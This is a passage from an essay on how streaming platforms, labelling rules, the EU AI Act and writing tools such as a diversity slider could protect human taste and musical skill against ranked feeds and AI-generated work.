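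The platform still decides how much such instructions count, but a third-party ranker would take that decision away from it. The platform would supply the candidates, and an outside service chosen by the user, perhaps run by a radio station or a library, would rank them. The social network Bluesky already lets people subscribe to feeds built by other users. On a large commercial platform, an outside ranker would need access to posts and some personal data, and somebody would have to pay for the computing. It could also end up ranking for engagement if advertising funded it.

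### Limiting and labelling AI-made work

Services can also limit how much AI-made work reaches people. Deezer labels the fully AI-generated tracks it detects and leaves them out of its recommendations, but anyone can still search for them. In January 2026, Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell directly to listeners, banned music made wholly or substantially by AI. It asks users to report suspected cases.

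Deezer's policy of not recommending AI tracks makes mass-producing them less profitable without stopping anyone from hearing a song they want. AI tracks get a small share of Deezer's streams, which is consistent with the policy working, but nobody can tell how much difference it makes without comparing Deezer with a similar service that does recommend them.

Both policies depend on detection, and even a good detector makes many mistakes at Deezer's scale. In April 2026, Deezer received nearly 75,000 AI tracks and about 95,000 others a day. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand human tracks would hide about 95 of them a day. If it missed one in a hundred AI tracks, about 750 a day would get through. Tracks from new generators may be harder to recognise until the detector is trained on them.

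When a platform mistakes a song for AI-generated work, the harm depends on the penalty. A musician whose song disappears from recommendations can appeal while her fans can still find it, but a ban removes the song altogether. Bandcamp also has to decide how much AI use counts as substantial. It might or might not allow a song whose writer started with a generated draft, rewrote a verse and cut a bridge.

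Voluntary labels don't require software that detects AI. Spotify, for example, supports an industry standard for credits that state whether AI produced the vocals, the instruments or the mix. But people who fear that a label will put listeners off have the strongest incentive to omit it.

The EU's AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies that provide generators to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Generators already on the market have a few extra months to meet this requirement. People who publish deepfakes must disclose that they are deepfakes, with a lighter duty for obviously artistic work. A new song by an invented singer may therefore carry a hidden mark but no visible label, and listeners would learn that it was synthetic only if their app detected the mark and displayed a notice.

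Labelling generated songs does not restore a lost skill, because a listener may be unable to say what is wrong with a song even if they know it is generated. Labels may still help human musicians keep an audience, which would give them a reason to practise and teach. Music lessons and paid work for beginners would protect skill more directly.

### Tools that ask more of the writer

AI tools rarely show writers whether other people are getting the same ideas. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) describes an interface that tries to show this. When a writer enters a request, the software has a model answer it 12 times and draws a map of the answers, with a yellow zone where they cluster. The writer can place her own draft on the map and use a slider to ask for text further from the zone.

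The slider works by comparing a larger language model with a smaller one. Each gives every possible next word a score, and the software calculates

adjusted score = larger model's score − λ × smaller model's score

Here λ is the position of the slider. Suppose the next word in "time is a ..." could be "river", with scores of 5 from the larger model and 4 from the smaller, or "thief", with scores of 4 and 1. At λ = 0, "river" wins by 5 to 4. At λ = 0.5, "thief" wins by 3.5 to 3, because the software subtracts half of the smaller model's score, which is higher for the more obvious word. Other rules penalise common phrases and block words that would make the text incoherent.

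In tests on 1,500 generated texts, the tool raised diversity by 85 to 167 per cent, depending on the task. Of the 16 people who tried it, 11 said they would use the strong setting for several tasks, while three said the same of ordinary output. The study is small and the models are modest by current standards. The tool also identifies only what is common for one model, so it could miss clichés that human writers overuse. Khan and Wester don't claim that it makes anyone creative, and a writer who accepts whatever the slider produces has handed over the search for originality as well as the writing.

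A tool could instead require a human attempt first, so the songwriter would have to enter a rough chorus before seeing any drafts. In the co-writing experiments, the assistant's opinion influenced people from their first sentence, so starting alone would at least give her a record of what she thought beforehand, as well as some practice. The effect on variety is harder to predict, since the experiments on human plans and AI ideas had conflicting results. None of them tested a compulsory first attempt, and people in a hurry could type a few words to get past it. A teacher can insist on a real attempt, but a company that did so might lose customers to a faster rival.

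### Who decides which tastes to protect

Many of these measures can be criticised as paternalistic. A platform that promotes string quartets over dance music because it thinks they are better puts its own taste in place of its listeners'. Even the sleep campaign was based on the assumption that people should be in bed at three in the morning.

Leaving a ranking formula unchanged also favours some works over others, because of the weights already in it, but that doesn't justify any particular alternative. Measures that protect people's ability to choose are easier to defend than measures that protect particular tastes. A feed setting that stays where the user left it doesn't favour any kind of music. The Dutch court defended such a setting on the grounds of autonomy, freedom of choice and control over how people receive information. A platform can also let users set some of the values, for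 example by asking the film viewer how closely her recommendations should follow her history.

Excluding AI tracks from recommendations favours some works over others, and is unfair to people who make good songs with a generator. Deezer's reason for doing so doesn't depend on taste, since it attributes most plays of these tracks to fraud. A service without that problem would need a different justification, such as evidence that its listeners want the policy.

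### What individual choices cannot change

A label, a better writing tool or a switch that turns off a feed's ranking can help a person who wants to use her own judgement, but it does little about the pressure on everyone else to delegate theirs. Suppose listeners with a ranked feed play a song 1,000 times if its chorus comes early and 600 times if it comes late, but would play either version 800 times if they chose for themselves. If 5 per cent of them turn the ranking off, the early version gets 990 plays and the late one 610. The songwriter's reward for an early chorus falls only from 400 extra plays to 380, and half the listeners would have to turn the ranking off to halve it.

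Changing the default ranking would alter that reward for every songwriter at once. Limits on recommending AI-made work also affect every user of the service, as do prizes and commissions that pay for originality. Calibration mainly serves the individual viewer, but it could help makers of less popular genres if many platforms adopted it.

A platform that acts alone may lose users to competitors that don't act, so some collective measures need the law. The European Commission has started to look beyond optional controls to the default design. In July 2026 it preliminarily found that the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook breaks the DSA. Meta may have to change key features or pay a fine that could reach billions of euros, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026). Computer Weekly's *European Commission TikToks addictive design breaches EU law* reports a similar preliminary finding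 about TikTok, where the Commission objects to endless scrolling and autoplay. If the Commission confirms these findings, people who never open the settings could benefit too.
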